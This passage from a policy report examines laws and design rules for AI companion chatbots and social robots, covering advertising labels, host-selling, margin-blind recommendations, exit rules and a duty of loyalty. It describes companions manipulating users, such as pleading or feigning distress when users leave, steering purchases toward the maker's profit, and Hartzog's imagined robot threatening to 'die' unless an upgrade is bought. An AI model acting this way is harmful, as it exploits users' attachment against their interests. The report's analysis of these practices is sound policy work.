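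Leaving out minors' accounts meets one of the main objections, provided Character.AI knows which accounts those are. The account of a 15-year-old who entered a false birth year and got past the age checks would be transferred with the adults' accounts. The company also doesn't say whether it will delete the data it holds back. And if it trained its models on teenagers' chats, the buyer will still get whatever the models learned from them. Jones wants the court to pause the sale until it is clear how the company built the models.

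### What users could take with them

Portability means being able to take data out of one product and use it in another. An export of chats would preserve a record of the relationship, and a list of stored facts could save a new companion from asking again about a user's dead mother. But neither would include the model or the hidden instructions that shaped the replies. De Freitas and colleagues cite research in which changes in character, more than lost memories, led people to judge that someone had become a different person. If users judge companions the same way, keeping the memories, which are easier to export, would matter less than keeping the character.

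Open software can keep a device working after its maker has gone. After announcing the closure, Embodied released OpenMoxie, which lets an owner run a Moxie from a home computer. Using it takes some technical skill, and it relies on a language model from OpenAI, which that company can change or withdraw. Running a copy of the original model on the owner's computer would avoid that dependence, if the maker were willing to release the model and the computer were powerful enough. But then no company could alter the companion remotely, even to fix it after it gave a child dangerous advice.

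Money held in reserve could pay for the servers while owners prepare for a shutdown. At $10 a month per robot, a year's service costs $120 per robot, or $6 million for 50,000 robots. The maker would have to put the money in a separate trust when it sold each robot, because creditors could otherwise claim it in a bankruptcy. A year would give parents time to explain the shutdown to a child, and skilled volunteers time to write replacement software. The reserve wouldn't stop a healthy company from changing the robot's character.

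## Rules and designs that could protect users

American states have passed many chatbot laws since 2025, but few of them restrict what a companion product may sell. The earliest laws mainly required companies to disclose that a chatbot is an AI and to refer suicidal users to crisis services, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026). Newer laws also limit emotional manipulation, but mostly of under-18s. An adult who chats with a retailer's smart speaker every evening still depends largely on general consumer law.

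### What the new laws say about selling

| Law | Whom the rules below cover | In force from | What it says about selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah's HB 452 | Users of mental health chatbots | May 2025 | Advertisements need labels, and makers can't target them using what the user says |
| New York's companion law | All users | November 2025 | Nothing |
| California's SB 243 | All users, with extra rules for minors | January 2026 | Nothing |
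| New York's law on unsafe features | Minors | 1 January 2027 | Nothing directly, but it bans emotional appeals |
| Connecticut's and Washington's laws | Minors | 1 January 2027 | No purchases framed as necessary to the relationship |
| Georgia's law | Minors | 1 July 2027 | The same ban |
| California's Adam's Law | Minors | 1 July 2027 | The same ban, plus limits on advertising |

Of these laws, only Utah's both restricts selling and is already in force in December 2026.

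A smart speaker may not legally count as a companion chatbot. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot Laws*, compared 12 states' laws and found that most exempt stand-alone voice assistants. California's SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) exempts a speaker only if it neither sustains a relationship across multiple interactions nor produces replies likely to cause an emotional response. This is narrower than the exemption described in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, which lists voice-activated assistants among the excluded devices. An Echo that only sets timers would be exempt under SB 243, but Alexa+ might not be, because it remembers past conversations and sympathises over a lost match.

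New York's 2025 law requires a notice that the user is talking to an AI at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Recent AI Regulatory Developments in the United States* (2026). The law applies only to chatbots that remember earlier interactions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and carry on a dialogue about personal matters. A maker could probably avoid the requirement by removing the unprompted questions.

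The state's second law covers far more systems. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) bans flattery, emotional appeals and any suggestion of a personal relationship with a child. It also stops a chatbot from using personal matters that a child mentioned in an earlier session or more than 12 hours ago. The text doesn't mention advertising, so the law would allow a chatbot to show a child a clearly labelled pizza advertisement but not to say it would be sad if the child didn't order.

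The governor signed that law on 28 October. In *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, LaCasse quotes the policy analyst Justine Gluck, who finds it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State complained that an earlier draft would cover shopping and voice assistants. The law does exempt chatbots that only provide customer service or product information and can't discuss anything else. That seems a sensible boundary, because a shop has little intimacy to exploit if its chatbot can't discuss personal matters such as a break-up.

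Congress has moved more slowly. By August 2026 the House had passed the KIDS Act, according to *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026). The bill's chatbot provisions cover disclosure, breaks and mental health safeguards, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots' effects on children and how they make money from engagement. Frankfurt Kurnit's *When an AI Teddy Bear Crosses the Line* notes that the agency used its 6(b) authority. That authority lets it demand information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The questions about money go further than most of the state laws, but the inquiry doesn't require companies to change anything, and it didn't include Amazon.

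States can also use general consumer law against chatbots without new legislation. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

### Advertising labels

The easiest remedy is to label paid recommendations as they are made, since a spoken disclosure takes about two seconds. In Utah, a mental health chatbot that advertises a product must identify the advertisement and disclose any sponsorship, business affiliation or agreement to promote the product, according to Counsel Stack's *Utah Statutes* (2026).

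The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices already bans undisclosed paid rankings in search results. For talking robots, DLA Piper advises makers to say something like "These are sponsored results" right beside the recommendation, and to make unsponsored alternatives easy to find. Making alternatives easy to find may help more than the disclosure, because a smart speaker usually offers only one or two suggestions.

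The evidence for labels is weak, since a warning and labels made no clear difference to how many people chose sponsored books. A maker could also comply by having a warm voice say "sponsored" and then praise the product for half a minute. A rule about payments from sponsors would miss a retailer that recommends a pan because it earns more on it. Utah's reference to business affiliation might cover recommendations of the retailer's own brand, but probably not recommendations that earn it a higher fee from an independent seller. Labels are still useful to researchers and regulators, who can count them.

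Notices that a chatbot is an AI have a similar weakness. The heaviest user in the 28-day ChatGPT trial averaged 28 minutes a day, so a reminder every three hours would rarely reach even that user. The impression of a relationship also builds over many conversations. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) raises this concern about a robot used with autistic children, who may gradually come to believe they are forming a relationship the robot can't have.

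### Keeping advertising out of intimate conversations

A stronger rule would stop advertisers from using intimate conversations at all. The closest is a Utah law that forbids suppliers of mental health chatbots from using what someone says to decide whether to show an advertisement, which product to advertise or how to present it (Utah Legislature, 2025). The law protects adults as well as children, and nobody has to prove that the advertising did harm.

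Utah's law on mental health chatbots still lets a supplier use a conversation to decide when to advertise the chatbot itself, so a subscription company could offer an upgrade to someone who has just described a panic attack. A companion that provides comfort without offering therapy probably falls outside the law. Fines go up to $2,500 per violation. Mondaq's *Utah Enacts AI Amendments Targeted at Mental Health Chatbots and Generative AI* describes a defence for suppliers that adopt a suitable policy, follow it and file it with the state.

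California's Adam's Law covers ordinary companions but protects only minors. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the law, which is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. The final text, reproduced by CalMatters (2026), requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from asking a child for gifts or purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". It also bans selling personal information from a child's chats or using it to target advertisements.

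The law still allows advertisements based on a child's age, rough location, device and "expressed interest in goods or services" during the current session. Suppose a 14-year-old types that nobody at school talks to her and that she wants the trainers everyone else has. The maker can't use her loneliness to target an advertisement, but it can show her one for trainers in the same conversation. If she asks which pair to buy, the chatbot may recommend one, and the law doesn't require the recommendation to be impartial.

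Legislators seem to have loosened part of California's companion chatbot bill. *Companion chatbots* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, says the June draft would prevent chatbots from "facilitating product advertisements during chats". Trade associations had objected to the bill's burden on companies, and a startup group said the costs would fall disproportionately on small firms. The final law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from independent audits until 2032.

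Under Adam's Law, children and parents can sue only if a financial loss exceeds $1,000 per child, so a girl who spent $200 to keep her chatbot happy would need a public prosecutor to act. The prosecutor could seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, which could add up to a large sum for an app with many young users.

Adults may also benefit from advertising protections meant for minors, because a company that doesn't check ages must apply them to everyone. This gives companies that earn well from advertising to adults a good reason to check users' ages.

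The evidence for these bans is fairly indirect. In the book experiment, people made more sponsored choices when pitches were tailored, but nobody has tested whether banning intimate information from advertising would lead people to regret fewer purchases. The drawback is more certain, because advertising pays for free plans, and somebody who can't afford a subscription might prefer a companion with advertisements to none.

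A total ban on advertising within conversations would be simpler to enforce, since the maker wouldn't have to decide what counts as intimate. But the maker could still email the user an advertisement an hour later, so the ban would also need a rule on targeting.

### The rule against characters who sell to children

In 1974 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, told television stations not to let characters from a children's programme advertise products during that programme or immediately before or after it. Regulators call this practice host selling. The FCC thought it took unfair advantage of the trust that children place in characters they know. Stations can still advertise cereal at those times, as long as no character from the programme recommends it.

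A companion product could follow the same principle by keeping paid offers separate from the assistant's help. For example, the assistant would help a user with dinner, while paid offers would appear on a separate card or in a different voice. The assistant wouldn't praise the offers or ask the user about toppings.

The book experiment provides some support for a rule against paid persuasion. Most of the extra sales came from the chatbot's arguments rather than the placement of the sponsored books, so the rule could prevent much of the steering while still allowing sponsored listings. The maker would lose those extra sales, and the rule might annoy users who want to order something, such as a pizza, in one conversation.

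A companion needs a stricter rule than a cartoon bear on television does, in two respects. Regulators can say which advertisements run next to a scheduled programme, but a companion may be available all day. A companion may also adapt what it says to each user and remember what they confided last week, whereas the bear says the same thing to every child.

The case for a similar rule for companion products is weaker in other respects. The FCC was protecting children aged 12 and under, who may not understand what an advertisement is, while many users of companion products are adults. American courts have also allowed the government more control over licensed broadcasters than over most other speakers, so a rule for chatbots could face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment.

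The broadcasting rule was also easy to get round. A character could sell toys during another programme, and a cartoon series about a toy can make children want it without any advertisements. The FCC later had to restrict programmes from displaying the addresses of websites where their characters sold things. A companion's maker could similarly stop it from mentioning pizza but have it offer to put the user through to a "friend" who knows about food.

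### Recommendations that ignore the maker's margins

A retailer doesn't need advertisers in order to steer, because it earns more on some goods than on others. The remedy is to keep information about those earnings away from the system that makes recommendations. One way to state the requirement is

**R(q, m) = R(q, m′)**

Here R is the product the assistant recommends, and q is everything that matters to the user, including the request, price, quality and delivery time. The variable m is the maker's margins and payments, and m′ is any other set of them. The equation means that changing what the maker earns mustn't change what the assistant recommends.

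An auditor can test whether profit margins determine what a retailer's assistant recommends. Suppose the retailer earns $9 on one pan and $4 on another, and the assistant recommends the first. The auditor swaps the two figures in a test copy of the system and asks again. If the assistant now recommends the second pan, the margin determined its answer. Outsiders can't run this test without access to the system, so a law would have to require companies to provide it.

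A maker could pass the test and still favour profitable goods. For instance, it might rank products by delivery speed when the fastest ones come from its own warehouses and earn it extra fees. Users care about delivery speed, so an auditor would struggle to prove that the maker had given it too much weight. A maker could also leave rival goods out of the list it gives the assistant.

Honest recommendations would cost the maker whatever it earns by steering users, and may cost buyers something too. If a retailer sells speakers cheaply because it expects to make money from recommendations, making those recommendations honest could raise the price of the speakers. But where margins are thin and customers are alert, the maker may earn little from steering anyway.

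European law already restricts self-preferencing, but only by powerful companies. DLA Piper explains that a dominant company may break competition law by favouring its own goods, and that the Digital Markets Act restricts the practice on designated services of the largest platforms, called gatekeepers. The act may also stop a gatekeeper from offering a robot at an attractive price only to people who turn on its payment service. This would limit one kind of cross-subsidy. When the European Commission first designated gatekeepers in 2023, it listed Amazon's marketplace and advertising service but not Alexa.

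Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that distort people's behaviour through deliberately manipulative techniques, or by exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation. It doesn't name loneliness as one of those weaknesses. The ban applies only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely, so it doesn't cover a companion that merely steers a user to a second-best frying pan.

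The directive on unfair practices is better suited to everyday attempts to steer users, because it covers misleading or manipulative selling even when the losses are modest. The law firm DLA Piper argues that applying the directive to robots should take emotional attachment into account, though this is the firm's interpretation and not a court ruling.

The European Commission plans to propose a Digital Fairness Act in the last quarter of 2026 to deal with dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalisation. The proposal would need approval from the European Parliament and the member states before becoming law.

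### Processing on the device

Local processing limits data collection. If a smart speaker processes speech without sending audio to a server, the maker has no recording for its staff to review, hackers to steal or software to search for signs of a sore throat. Paro, a robotic seal, already comforts people offline, although it doesn't have to answer questions.

The main cost of running a language model on the device itself is the faster processor and extra memory it needs. The device's answers will probably be worse than those of a large model in a data centre, and the maker will find it harder to correct dangerous behaviour if owners keep the device offline.

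Local processing does little to stop a maker from using conversations for advertising, because the maker can still upload the text, as Amazon did under its old setting, or just a conclusion drawn from it, such as "has a cat". A useful rule would therefore limit what data can leave the device and for what purpose.

A less burdensome alternative is for the product not to remember earlier conversations. Adam's Law requires this memory to be off by default for minors, and only a parent can turn it on, although the rules are looser from the age of 16. Turning memory off would probably reduce attachment only slightly, since memory had few clear effects in Kirk and colleagues' trial. It is less convenient for users, who have to repeat details such as a nut allergy. The law exempts information that is necessary to "enable user preferences", and a maker could try to claim that this covers much of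 a user's shopping history.

### A clean exit

Rules can make it easier to cancel an account or limit what a chatbot says when a user tries to leave. The settlement over Prime requires Amazon to make cancellation simple. According to Eichen and Leong, most of the five states with detailed lists of banned tactics (Connecticut, Georgia, New York, Oregon and Washington) forbid chatbots from simulating distress, loneliness or abandonment when a minor tries to leave or delete an account.

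These laws may ban the wrong tactic. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, messages that played on fear of missing out kept people longer than messages that claimed hurt, and didn't make them more inclined to quit the app. A maker could therefore comply by replacing "Please don't leave, I need you!" with "By the way, I took a selfie today", and might keep users longer by doing so.

A simpler rule would require the product to reply to a goodbye only once, without a question, a new topic or any claim about its feelings. It could say "Goodbye and take care," for example. Software could test thousands of farewells against this rule, and makers would need an exception only for users who seem to be in danger. Makers would probably lose only seconds of conversation per goodbye. The rule wouldn't help people who never say goodbye, or those whose companion has spent months telling them it will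 always be there.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed something similar for adults as well as children. Its draft rules on humanlike AI services said that companions must not obstruct users who want to leave and must stop when a user asks. The draft would also ban "emotional traps" that lead people into unreasonable decisions, which could include purchases. Any final version may differ.

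Exit rules can also require companies to let users export their chats, though an export wouldn't carry the companion's character to a new product.

### Hartzog's dying vacuum cleaner

In *Unfair and Deceptive Robots* (2015), the law professor Woodrow Hartzog asks what regulators should do about a robot that exploits its owner's affection. He describes his family's Roomba, which they had named Rocco, and imagines a later version with a cute face and a personality. It tells jokes and asks how everyone is feeling. After years of service, it starts to cough and tells him that it will die unless he buys a software upgrade.

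The robot's plea might not be deceptive. If the old software really is about to stop working, "I'll die" is a dramatic way of saying so. Hartzog therefore looks to the FTC's power over unfair practices as well as deceptive ones. The agency's policy is to prevent sales methods that take advantage of "an obstacle to the free exercise of consumer decisionmaking". Its examples include a seller who takes apart a home appliance for inspection and refuses to reassemble it until the customer signs a service contract.

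Hartzog also cites a case against the Arthur Murray dance studios, whose teams of salesmen wouldn't let a customer leave the room without signing. A companion that won't accept a goodbye closely resembles those salesmen, except that anyone can close an app, while the studio's customer was physically in a room with them. The FTC's test requires harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid, so a case against a companion's maker would depend largely on whether attachment makes it unreasonable to expect someone to refuse. No experiment has yet tested that on people who have owned a companion for years.

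He recommends the FTC partly because it has an established body of law and tends to avoid sudden policy changes. He also admits that robots that nudge people are the "murkiest" area, and that it would be hard to set consistent limits on using emotional attachment to make a sale.

Reviewing the article for Jotwell in 2015, Margot Kaminski called his view of the agency a little too rosy. She pointed out that critics consider the agency's settlements arbitrary, and that it protects the person who buys a robot but not a visitor to the house. The Alexa lawsuits support her second criticism, because the strongest claims came from people who had never registered a device.

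Deception law might still be enough if makers routinely lied about their robots. Hartzog later helped Gunawan, Gillespie and colleagues (2025) check whether they did, in *Promises, Promises*. The team bought four social robots (Eilik, Miko 3, Moxie and Vector 2.0) at prices from $139 to $800. They collected 174 claims from the robots' packaging, manuals and web pages, tested 64 of them by using the robots, and read 168 customer reviews.

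The robots at least minimally fulfilled 98% of the claims the researchers tested, or all but about one. "Minimally" is a low standard, and customers complained that some robots performed poorly or were hard to operate. Grander claims are also harder to test in a laboratory. *Social robotics for children* found that many sellers' websites implied that robots had inner lives, and even that they would love the child.

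Still, the result suggests that a regulator who looks only for broken promises will miss most of what is distinctive about these products. A robot can do everything its packaging promises and still use a child's affection to sell an upgrade. A promise can also be true when researchers test it and worthless soon afterwards, as Moxie's owners found when the robot's maker closed.

### A duty of loyalty

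A duty of loyalty would require a company to put users' interests ahead of its own in defined matters. Neil Richards and Hartzog argue in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021) that when people trust a company and expose themselves to it, the company shouldn't design its products or use their data in ways that conflict with their best interests. Consent wouldn't excuse disloyalty, which would change cases like *Garner* and *Gray*, in which Amazon won largely because it had disclosed what it did.

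Hartzog noted in 2015 that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau can act against a provider of financial products that takes unreasonable advantage of a customer's reasonable reliance on it to act in the customer's interests. A companion that invites people to confide in it also invites that kind of reliance, but the bureau has no authority over the sale of ordinary retail goods.

The usual objection is that nobody can say what loyalty requires when a person's wishes and welfare differ. Suppose a man tells his companion in March that he is saving for a deposit on a flat. At midnight in June, he asks it to order a $900 guitar. Placing the order would follow his latest instruction but set back the plan he made in a calmer moment. The guitar might also make him happier than the flat would. A law that required the retailer to decide would be paternalistic, and few people would want a companion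 that refuses their orders for their own good.

A narrower duty avoids much of this problem. It would require the maker to keep its own interests out of the decision, but not to work out what is best for the man. The assistant wouldn't be allowed to choose the guitar for its profit margin or mention it because he had sounded lonely that evening. It could remind him once about the deposit and then place the order. The law treats trustees in roughly this way, forbidding them to profit secretly from an investment but tolerating a poor one made in good faith.

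A narrow duty of loyalty leaves out harms that don't involve a sale. A warm companion may leave someone sadder at the end of each week's conversations, as happened in Kirk and colleagues' trial, although the person chose it and enjoys it. To decide whether that warmth is disloyal, a judge would have to decide how much longing is good for people, and judges are no better placed to do that than anyone else. Specific rules, such as one on goodbyes, seem more suitable for such harms.

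Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a different objection in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argued that company directors already owe duties to shareholders, and that a company that depends on targeted advertising can't serve its users loyally without giving up that advertising. They also worried that a vague duty of loyalty would let such companies look trustworthy without affecting their income. A statute could tell directors which duty comes first, as other laws do when they require spending on safety. But a maker might still comply with a vague duty without changing much, by writing a loyalty policy, appointing an officer to oversee it and defining users' interests as personalised offers.

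Under a broad duty of loyalty, a cautious maker might remove useful features because it couldn't predict what a court would call disloyal, and a small company would be less able to bear that risk than Amazon. A list of forbidden conflicts of interest would be more predictable, but makers would look for conflicts that weren't on it.

### One advertisement under each rule

The table compares the remedies using Amazon's example of a paid pizza suggestion on a Friday night. It assumes that the user is an adult and that each rule applies to Alexa+, though none clearly does now.

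| Rule | What would happen to the pizza advertisement | Could outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Alexa says that Papa Johns paid, then takes the order | Yes, by listening |
| Utah's limit on targeting | The request for dinner ideas can't trigger it | Partly, with test accounts |
| California's limit on targeting | It can appear, but without using the toppings from past conversations | Partly, with test accounts |
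| Host-selling rule | It appears separately, and Alexa doesn't pitch it | Yes, by listening |
| Separation from margins | Alexa suggests pizza only if it would have done so unpaid | Only with access to the system |
| Processing on the device | No change, if the speaker can still fetch advertisements | Partly, by watching its internet traffic |
| Clean exit | No change, unless the user has said goodbye | Yes, with test conversations |
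| Narrow duty of loyalty | Alexa can't let the payment or the user's mood decide what it suggests | Mostly through lawsuits and company records |

Utah's rule would do the most to keep advertising out of the conversation, but it would also block a welcome offer to someone who wants a pizza. The host-selling rule would allow the offer as long as Alexa didn't pitch it. That rule would also be easy to check, because anyone with an Echo could hear whether Alexa was selling.
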